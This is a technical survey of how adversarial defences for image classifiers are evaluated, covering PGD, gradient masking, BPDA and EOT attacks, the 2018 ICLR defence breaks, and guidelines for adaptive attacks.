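# Fixed attack suites and the adversarial defences they can fairly evaluate

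## What a robustness score from attacks shows

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, trained on labelled pictures and tested on pictures kept back from training. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly. A network with very high clean accuracy can still be easy to fool. Someone who knows the network can usually make it mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the colour values by amounts a person would hardly notice. An adversarial defence is a way of training or building a classifier so that its labels stay correct under this kind of interference. Researchers normally measure a defence by attacking it and counting the pictures that are still labelled correctly.

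A robustness score is hard to interpret because it depends on the attacks as well as the defence. A weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

### What the attacker may do

Any claim about a defence needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how far they may change the input. An adversarial example is an input changed within that limit so that the classifier gets it wrong.

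Most of the numbers in this field come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so to the network it is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The most common limit uses the l-infinity norm, which is simply the largest change to any single number in the list. With a radius of 8/255, the allowed region around a picture x is

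B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1, for every i }

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. Researchers call the set of images allowed by this limit the l-infinity ball, although geometrically it is a box. The customary limit is 4/255 of the range for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and often 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are close to pure black and white.

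The usual limits on changes to an input are small enough that the true label should stay the same. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. A real attacker has no reason to stay within these limits, which are popular because everyone can agree on whether an attack obeyed them.

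The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, above all its gradients, which give the direction to move each input value to make the output worse. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against the paper's strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. RobustBench assumes full white-box access. An attacker with that access can also use black-box methods, which work better against some defences.

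### The attack as a maximisation

To search for an adversarial example, the attacker needs a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The attacker's problem is

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x)

where f is the classifier. Mądry and colleagues built their defence on the same expression. They choose the network's weights so that the average of this maximum is as small as possible, which in practice means attacking every training picture and then training on the result. That procedure is adversarial training.

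The standard method for the maximisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of it, for the l-infinity ball, is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L) )

The attack first computes the gradient ∇L of the loss with respect to the input. It then keeps only the gradient's sign, so every colour value moves by the same amount α, up if that raises the loss and down otherwise. Finally, the projection P moves any value outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it.

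Take a colour value of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, a step of 2 and the usual limit of 8. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would bring it to 130, and the projection puts it back to 128. For a value that starts at 252 the ceiling is 255, since no brighter pixel exists. The attack does this for all 3,072 values together, recomputes the gradient at the new picture, and repeats. (The older Fast Gradient Sign Method is a single step of the full permitted size.)

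PGD isn't guaranteed to find the highest loss that the allowed perturbations can produce, because the loss has many local maxima and PGD stops at whichever one it reaches. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. They conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are informative, so the conjecture can't be relied on for a defence whose gradients don't help an attack increase the loss.

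### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The goal is to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed change. Checking every change is hard. Most of these networks are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and the check is easy. But if k units could be either on or off under the allowed changes, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns to consider. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximation is hard for a related measure, the smallest total change (in the l1 norm) that fools a network of n units. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm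 can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true value.

For some small networks, exact robust accuracy can be computed and compared with the result of an attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) was the first to determine it for an MNIST classifier at radius 0.1, by solving an optimisation problem with one on/off variable for each undecided unit. The exact figure was 95.62%, close to the 95.89% measured with PGD. For a network of the same design trained for radius 0.4, PGD gave 60.78% but the exact figure was 51.02%, a gap of almost ten points, even though the network had not been built to frustrate attacks.

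How a network was trained affects how hard it is to check. In one comparison, two networks had the same layout of 4,804 units. Checking the one trained to make its robustness provable took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture. Checking the adversarially trained one took 136 seconds and still left some pictures undecided.

### Bounds from above and from below

Researchers therefore have to work with bounds for anything large. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 850 of the 1,000 pictures in a test set. The 150 errors count against robust accuracy because an attacker is allowed to leave a picture unchanged. Of the other 850 pictures, one attack breaks 250 and a second breaks 240, with 200 in common, so together they break 290. That leaves 560, so robust accuracy is at most 56%.

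"At most" is exact here. For a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, each of the 290 breaks is a counterexample that anyone can check by confirming that the altered picture lies inside the box, feeding it to the complete defence and looking at the label. How the attacker found the picture doesn't matter. (A randomised classifier can label the same picture differently on two tries, so robust accuracy has to be defined differently for it.) We know only that two particular attacks failed to break the 560 survivors. A third attack may break some or all of them, so it can lower the figure but never raise it.

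A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction on a given input. The share of test pictures that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas a score from attacks is an upper bound. If 400 of the 1,000 pictures in the example meet both conditions, robust accuracy is between 40% and 56%.

Interval arithmetic is one simple way to get a certificate. It replaces each input value with the interval of values it could take, then computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the picture is safe. The ranges are too wide because they include combinations that no real input produces, so a failed proof doesn't show that the picture is unsafe. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small MNIST networks, the best safe distance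 certified by such approximate methods was less than half the true one.

When researchers train a network to be provably robust, the lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks can nearly meet. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255 that had a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under attack of 36.69%, so its robust accuracy lies between those figures. They trained it with the help of a second network of the same architecture, which had received only adversarial training. The second network had a higher accuracy under attack, 41.99%, but the verifier could not settle any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. As far as has been proved, its robust accuracy could be almost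 anything below 42%.

Provability also reduces clean accuracy, which was 53.69% for the certified network and 73.55% for its helper. The highest certified accuracy in their comparison at this radius was 40.39%. The best scores from attacks on CIFAR-10 are above 70%, but nobody has a lower bound close to that for those networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at this radius and found a mean accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack, where each model's score under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

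### True and far from the truth

An upper bound on robust accuracy can be valid but useless, as "at most 100%" is for every classifier. A robustness score is more useful the closer it is to the true figure, which depends on whether the attacks worked.

They can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an example that is almost embarrassingly simple. A network produces a raw score for each class, the label is the class with the highest score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Multiply all the scores by 100 and every label stays the same, so robust accuracy stays the same too. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss does not. Writing z for the scores and p for the probabilities, it is

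∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

If the correct class's logit is 10 higher than the others, each wrong class has a small but usable probability of around 0.00005. If it is 1,000 higher, the computer rounds the wrong probabilities to zero and p_y to one. Every term in the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so the PGD step doesn't change the picture.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at nearly every input value. PGD had almost no effect on it until they divided the scores by a constant. In their full evaluation, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while their complete set of attacks left 40.22%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy.

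In the rest of this report, a defence escapes an evaluation when the attacks fail for technical reasons of this sort and leave the bound far above the real robust accuracy. A classifier published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, is a harder case. A standard set of attacks lowered that figure to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% by restarting one black-box attack 30 times instead of running it once. The standard attacks were enough to show that the original claim was badly wrong, but their result was still more than twice the real robust accuracy.

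### One suite for all, or one attack for each

A fixed attack suite is a set of attacks run with the same settings on every defence. The best known is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. It needs no tuning and relatively little computing time, and anyone can repeat the run. When two defences are tested this way, neither scores higher because its tester made less effort. But the comparison is fair only if the attacks work equally well on both defences, and a fixed suite can't be adapted to a defence on which they work less well. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test.

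An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker reads the code, finds the part that makes ordinary attacks fail, and writes a loss or a gradient computation that gets around it. An adaptive attack gives a much tighter bound if it is done well, but it takes expert labour for every new defence, and the result depends on who does the work. When an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the attacker may have missed something.

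The choice of attack can change how models rank. In April 2026, RobustBench listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack in one column and its lowest accuracy under any known attack in another. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already trained network, had 75.28% in the first column, the highest of the leading entries. An attack with gradients adapted to that operation had reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranked second, behind a model with 73.71% in both columns. Bunzel, using the AutoAttack column, still calls MeanSparse the most robust model on the list.

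Two points is a small correction, so the suite's score was a decent estimate for a defence like that one, but it was a poor estimate for the classifier of Xiao and colleagues. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the score alone. Deciding whether a fixed suite can fairly evaluate a defence, or whether the defence needs an attack designed for it, therefore requires examining the defence itself.

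## Gradient masking and the attacks that undid it, 2016 to 2018

Researchers use the term gradient masking when a network's gradients fail to lead PGD to mistakes that exist, as in the example of the multiplied scores. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. One such technique replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture. A small change to the input usually leaves the same training picture nearest, so the label does not change and an attack has no gradient to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them by attacking a smoothed version of the classifier and trying the results on the real one.

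Papernot and colleagues attacked defensive distillation, one of the two most successful defences of the time. It trains a second network to reproduce the class probabilities of a first, which flattens the output around the training pictures. The Fast Gradient Sign Method did poorly when it used the gradients of distilled MNIST networks. Papernot and colleagues then collected labels from the distilled network, trained an ordinary substitute network on them, and ran the same method on the substitute. The resulting pictures fooled the distilled network at every distillation setting they tried. A white-box attacker can use the network's internals as well as its outputs, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack isn't working properly.

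Adversarial training, the other leading defence, showed the same reversal, but only when the training attacks were small. A network trained at radius 0.15 fell to 43.29% of direct attacks at radius 0.4 and to 71.25% of attacks built on a substitute model. With training at radius 0.3, direct attacks succeeded more often (29.56%) than substitute-based ones (10.30%), as expected.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) explains why flattening fails. The defended model is flat very close to each training picture, but its mistakes a little further out remain. A substitute model is not flattened this way, so its gradients still point towards those mistakes. The paper concludes that a transfer attack can evade any defence that hinders the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions. That is too strong as a rule for testing, because adversarial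 examples transfer only between models that resemble each other. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

### Masking that a network picks up in training

Nobody has to design gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed how ordinary training can produce it. Suppose we train a network on adversarial examples from a single gradient step, because many steps cost too much. Training then lowers the loss at the picture x₁ that this one step reaches, and it can do so in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no picture in the allowed region has a high loss. Or the single step may become a bad attack, so that

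L(f(x₁), y) ≪ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x)

Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in Inception v3, an ImageNet network. A single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the ordinary version, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one), but its loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient there poorly predicted the loss elsewhere in the region.

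A one-step white-box attack caused the defended network to misclassify 26.6% of images, while images built on a different, undefended network raised the error rate to 36.3%. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient moved the attack out of the curved patch of the loss surface and made the single-step attack much stronger.

### What breaks the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined masking that results from how a defence is built, which they called obfuscated gradients. The masking can be unintentional, despite the name, because a designer may add a component to clean up images without noticing how it affects the gradient. They traced the problem to three causes.

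Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They come from numerically unstable calculations and from steps without a usable derivative, such as rounding, JPEG compression or a nearest-neighbour search. They can also occur when every step has a derivative, if following the gradient doesn't raise the loss over a useful distance.

Stochastic gradients come from a defence that randomly alters the picture or the network each time it runs. A gradient from one run reflects only that run's random choices. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows the probabilities of these choices but not which ones the defence will make next.

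Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations in which each step's output is the next step's input. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each step of a 200-step loop contributes a factor of 0.5, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If each factor is 2, the product is about 10⁶⁰, which is too large to store in single precision.

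These causes can occur together. Image quilting, for instance, rebuilds a picture from small patches of other pictures, a process that is both random and non-differentiable.

### BPDA: a stand-in on the way back

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to handle shattered gradients. A gradient computation has a forward pass, which calculates the output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives in reverse order. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, then replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass.

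The simplest case is a defence f(g(x)), where g cleans the picture and f is an ordinary classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient is the derivative of f at the cleaned picture multiplied by the derivative of g. If g is rounding, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But a cleaning step is useful only if it leaves the picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns its input unchanged has derivative 1, and the attacker uses that in place of the derivative of g:

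∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows this for JPEG compression in a few lines of code. The forward function compresses and decompresses the picture, and the backward function passes the gradient through unchanged.

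Gradient masking can be illustrated with a single pixel. Suppose the pixel has the value 0.60, the defence rounds values to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and the classifier changes its label when the rounded value passes 0.7. The loss is the rounded value minus 0.7, so a positive loss means a mistake. The defence rounds 0.60 to 0.50, which gives a loss of −0.20. Changing the pixel slightly doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel where it is.

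BPDA replaces the zero derivative with 1, so the gradient becomes +1, and PGD with a step of 2/255 takes the pixel to 0.608, 0.616, 0.624 and 0.631. The loss stays at −0.20 for the first three steps. The fourth takes the pixel past 0.625, where the defence starts rounding up to 0.75, so the loss jumps to +0.05 and the label flips. The pixel has moved by exactly 8/255, or about 0.031, which is within the usual limit.

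Using the real rounding on the forward pass matters because an attacker who used the identity function in both directions would be testing the classifier without its defence. That classifier would receive 0.631, which is below 0.7, so the attacker would conclude that the attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions was useless against one defence they studied and far less effective against another.

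In this example, rounding blocks many of the attacker's small changes and magnifies others. Only pixels within 8/255 of a rounding point can cross it, and these cover about a quarter of the range of pixel values. A pixel that does cross changes by 0.25 in the classifier's input, eight times the attacker's change. PGD's failure to make progress doesn't show which effect is greater.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same false security in heavily quantised networks, which use coarsely rounded numbers to run on small devices rather than to defend against attacks.

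The general form of BPDA covers a bad step anywhere in the network, including one whose output looks nothing like its input. Write the network as c(q(b(x))), where q is the bad step, b is everything before it and c everything after it. The attacker chooses a differentiable function s with s ≈ q and replaces only one factor:

true gradient: c′ · q′ · b′
BPDA gradient: c′ · s′ · b′

BPDA still evaluates the derivative c′ at the real output of q. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more iterations than PGD does on an ordinary network, but the errors tend to average out.

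Thermometer encoding needs the general form of BPDA. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because the value is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold, so it has no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues approximated the entry with threshold k/l by the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which is zero up to the threshold and then rises with x. The designers' own attack left a thermometer-encoded network with 50% accuracy at radius 0.031, roughly the usual 8/255. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at that radius and to 1% at half that radius.

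### EOT: averaging over the defence's choices

Suppose raising a pixel increases the loss at a rate of 3 in three runs out of ten and lowers it at a rate of 1 in the other seven. On average the loss rises, since 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so the attacker should raise the pixel. PGD uses one run per step and keeps only the gradient's sign, so it lowers the pixel in seven steps out of ten. The pixel therefore drifts the wrong way, even though each gradient is correct for its own run.

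The remedy came from work on physical objects. An adversarial example that works as an image file often fails when a camera views it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore looked for pictures that stay adversarial on average over a whole set of transformations T, and called the method Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. A randomised defence sets the attacker the same problem, except that the defender picks the transformations. With t standing for one random draw, the attack uses

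∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)), summed over k fresh draws t₁, …, t_k

The equality means that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Mucsányi and colleagues note that it holds when the function is smooth enough. The approximation on the right is a sample average, which the attacker recomputes at every step. If a random transformation also involves a step like rounding, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA.

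Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly drops some of the values inside a network. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and fixed some divisions by numbers close to zero. Together, these changes reduced the defence's accuracy from a respectable level to 0% at radius 0.031. The number of draws an attack needs varies greatly between defences.

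Another defence resized each picture at random and placed it at random within a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, giving 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of these combinations and reported 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". EOT draws fresh samples at each step instead of going through every combination, and it reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

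Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter criterion to rule out errors caused by chance. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. By this criterion, random resizing still had 0.0% accuracy, and activation pruning had less than 10%.

### Reparameterisation: getting rid of the loop

Suppose again that a defence has the form f(g(x)), but that g is now a long optimisation loop. Its gradient exists in principle and is useless in practice. The attacker can avoid it by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave alone. This requires a differentiable function h with

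x = h(z) and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The defence's output on such a picture is f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)). The loop g drops out, so the attacker adjusts z using gradients through f and h only.

Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, shows both the appeal of this idea and its weakness. It relies on a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture resembling a handwritten digit. For each input x the defence runs gradient descent from several random starting points to find the generated picture closest to x, and classifies that picture instead. The hope is that the generator can't reproduce the attacker's changes. Since any picture that G produces is its own closest match, Athalye and colleagues set h = G and solved

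minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over z

The first term keeps the result close to the original digit. The second falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and the constant c sets the balance between them. For every digit, this search found an adversarial example that the generator can produce, with changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

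Yet these pictures did not defeat the actual Defense-GAN, because its gradient descent is imperfect. Even when G can produce a picture exactly, the descent often finds a slightly different one and loses the adversarial change. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, replacing the gradient descent loop with the identity function in the backward pass, and reduced the accuracy to 55%.

They used BPDA in the same way on PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that moves each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy and thought an attack on the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed to differentiate through the procedure. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. Reparameterisation defeated only an idealised version of one defence, and the attacks on both real defences relied on BPDA. Researchers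 later disputed whether such a crude approximation is good enough for longer loops or for purification with diffusion models.

### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

These attacks formed part of a survey by Athalye and colleagues of the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness, leaving nine that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

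| Defence | Cause of masking | Data | Limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 5% |
| Input transformations | shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% |
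| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (l2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (l-infinity) | 15% |

The l2 norm measures the overall size of a change, and the survey scales it by the number of pixels. The rows use different datasets and limits, so Defense-GAN's 55% on easy MNIST digits doesn't mean it is stronger than adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

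Athalye and colleagues matched their attacks to the properties of five input transformations. Cropping and rescaling is random but differentiable, so EOT was enough. JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels are deterministic but not differentiable, so BPDA with the identity function was enough. Image quilting and a method that drops random pixels and fills them in again needed both techniques. The designers had reported over 60% accuracy for their best versions and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may be stronger under a weaker threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

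Local intrinsic dimensionality arguably shouldn't count as a broken defence, because its designers proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples, not to protect against them. It measures how far an input is from its neighbours inside the network. They had, however, argued that attackers would find it hard to evade as a detector. Their own attempt to evade it had failed on every picture because the gradient depended on the current nearest neighbours, which changed as the attack altered the picture. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

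The survey tested the version of adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, and no attack brought its accuracy below what they had claimed. Cascade adversarial training also matched its claimed accuracy, but that was only about 15% at half the usual radius, where ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70%. A defence can therefore be weak without masking its gradients.

Several designers had proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the combinations did no better than adversarial training alone. Adversarially trained networks with thermometer encoding were claimed to be 80% accurate. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the networks against their own, weaker attack, and the networks had not learned to resist a stronger one. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

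Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at the same time by another route. Their attack, SPSA, never computes a derivative. It picks a random direction v, in which every entry is +1 or −1, compares the loss J a short distance δ away on either side, and estimates the gradient as

[J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)] / (2δ) · v

averaged over many directions. In the rounding example, with δ = 0.03, it would compare pixel values of 0.63 and 0.57. The defence rounds these to 0.75 and 0.50, so the slope is visible. With δ = 0.01 it would compare 0.61 with 0.59 and find nothing, because both become 0.50. The distance δ has to be large enough to reach across the flat stretch.

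SPSA reduced accuracy to less than 10% for PixelDefend, less than 1% for random resizing, and 0% for the input transformations. It also reduced the accuracy of a denoising network from outside the conference from 75% to 0%. Adversarial training stayed at about 47%. Two groups using different methods thus broke the same three defences and found that adversarial training survived, so the results are unlikely to have depended on some peculiarity of BPDA.

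### Five warning signs

Most of the failures had left traces in the designers' own experiments. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that gradients may be masked:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
4. Random sampling within the allowed region, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
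5. A larger limit doesn't lead to more successes.

In each case an attack fails at something it should manage easily. For the third sign, an attacker with no limit on changes to the image should always succeed, because they can replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its original paper, where its accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack and 67% under adversarial examples from another network. Defense-GAN showed the third, since an unlimited attack had fooled even its most vulnerable version on only 30% of digits.

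Later comparisons gave some support to these signs of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared the accuracy of various networks under a single-step attack with their accuracy under AutoAttack. The two accuracies were correlated for most networks, and the outliers were those the paper had identified as masking their gradients.

The five signs can show that something is wrong with an evaluation. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers came to treat a clean result on all five as proof that their gradients were sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns the strength of the noise during training. Its original paper had reported that it passed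 all five tests.

Popovic and colleagues added the noise to an adversarially trained network for 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, more than six points below the noise-free baseline. All the variants they tried, on two kinds of network and at two limits, fell below that baseline under PGD with averaging. The networks remained fairly robust because of their adversarial training, and the noise had only made ordinary PGD less effective.

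The original study reported the clean result on the checklist, and a later study found the failure on different networks, so the two results don't describe exactly the same model. Still, noise of this kind could plausibly pass, because it makes each PGD step less accurate without stopping the attack. More steps and larger limits still help, and a white-box attack still beats guessing. All five tests check whether the attack behaves sensibly, which it can do while missing many adversarial examples. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the tests and caution that even this may not catch everything.

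Label smoothing trains a network to put slightly less than full probability on the correct class. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that it can mask gradients and inflate estimates of robustness without producing the shattered, random or vanishing gradients of the 2018 scheme. The paper proposes guiding the attack with gradients from a second model whose gradients are not masked.

Recent papers still use the 2018 checklist. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks three properties of its defence against it and counts the results as evidence against obfuscation. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector's gradients are informative, and part of its evidence is that transfer attacks on the detector do worse than white-box attacks. Transfer attacks would also do worse if the models used to create them were too different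 from the detector for their adversarial examples to carry over. The paper leaves the complete AutoAttack suite and a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

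## Attacks written by hand for each defence, 2019 to 2020

A warning sign can show that an attack isn't working properly, but someone still has to write one that does. Athalye and colleagues thought this was the designers' job, and wanted every paper proposing a defence to include an attempt at an adaptive attack on the final version. Designers who then change the defence need a new attack aimed at the changed version.

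### The guidelines of 2019

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded this demand into a long set of guidelines, with a checklist that they meant to update as the common mistakes changed. The guidelines start from a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each picture meet this standard, but a single random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

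Designers should then attack the complete defence as hard as they can, with a loss that suits it. Running well-known attacks with default settings isn't enough, since researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues also asked designers to publish their code and trained networks. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as evaluating them.

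Many of the checks take little effort. If doubling the number of steps makes PGD more successful, the original attack stopped too early. If an attack on a randomised defence fails even with the random choices held fixed, the attack is probably faulty. At an l-infinity radius of 0.5, no defence can do better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

Carlini and colleagues warned that their checklist was "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could pass every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known, did not pass them all. Some designers still treated the list as a form to fill in. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers it item by item in an appendix. The entry for the threat model describes the defence (it has no denoiser, for example)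 but leaves out what the attacker knows or may change. The entry for adaptive attacks lists two general-purpose methods and one attack designed for the model.

### Thirteen more defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got past every one. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results. The attacks used only known techniques, such as PGD, BPDA and EOT, so Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way people ran evaluations rather than a lack of tools.

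The case reports show that four of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive evaluation, so "nearly all" overstates the share that did. The other nine defences are more instructive because their designers had tried and failed to break them.

Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) mentions reviewers' concerns about this choice. Tramèr and colleagues did publish their results for every defence they had initially selected, and acknowledged that some of the techniques might still improve robustness in another form.

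### From reading the paper to breaking the defence

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper for reasons its evaluation might have failed, then read the code. They formed hypotheses from what they found, wrote a loss that gradient ascent could increase, and chose a method of optimising it. They then repeated the process, using what they had learned from failed attempts.

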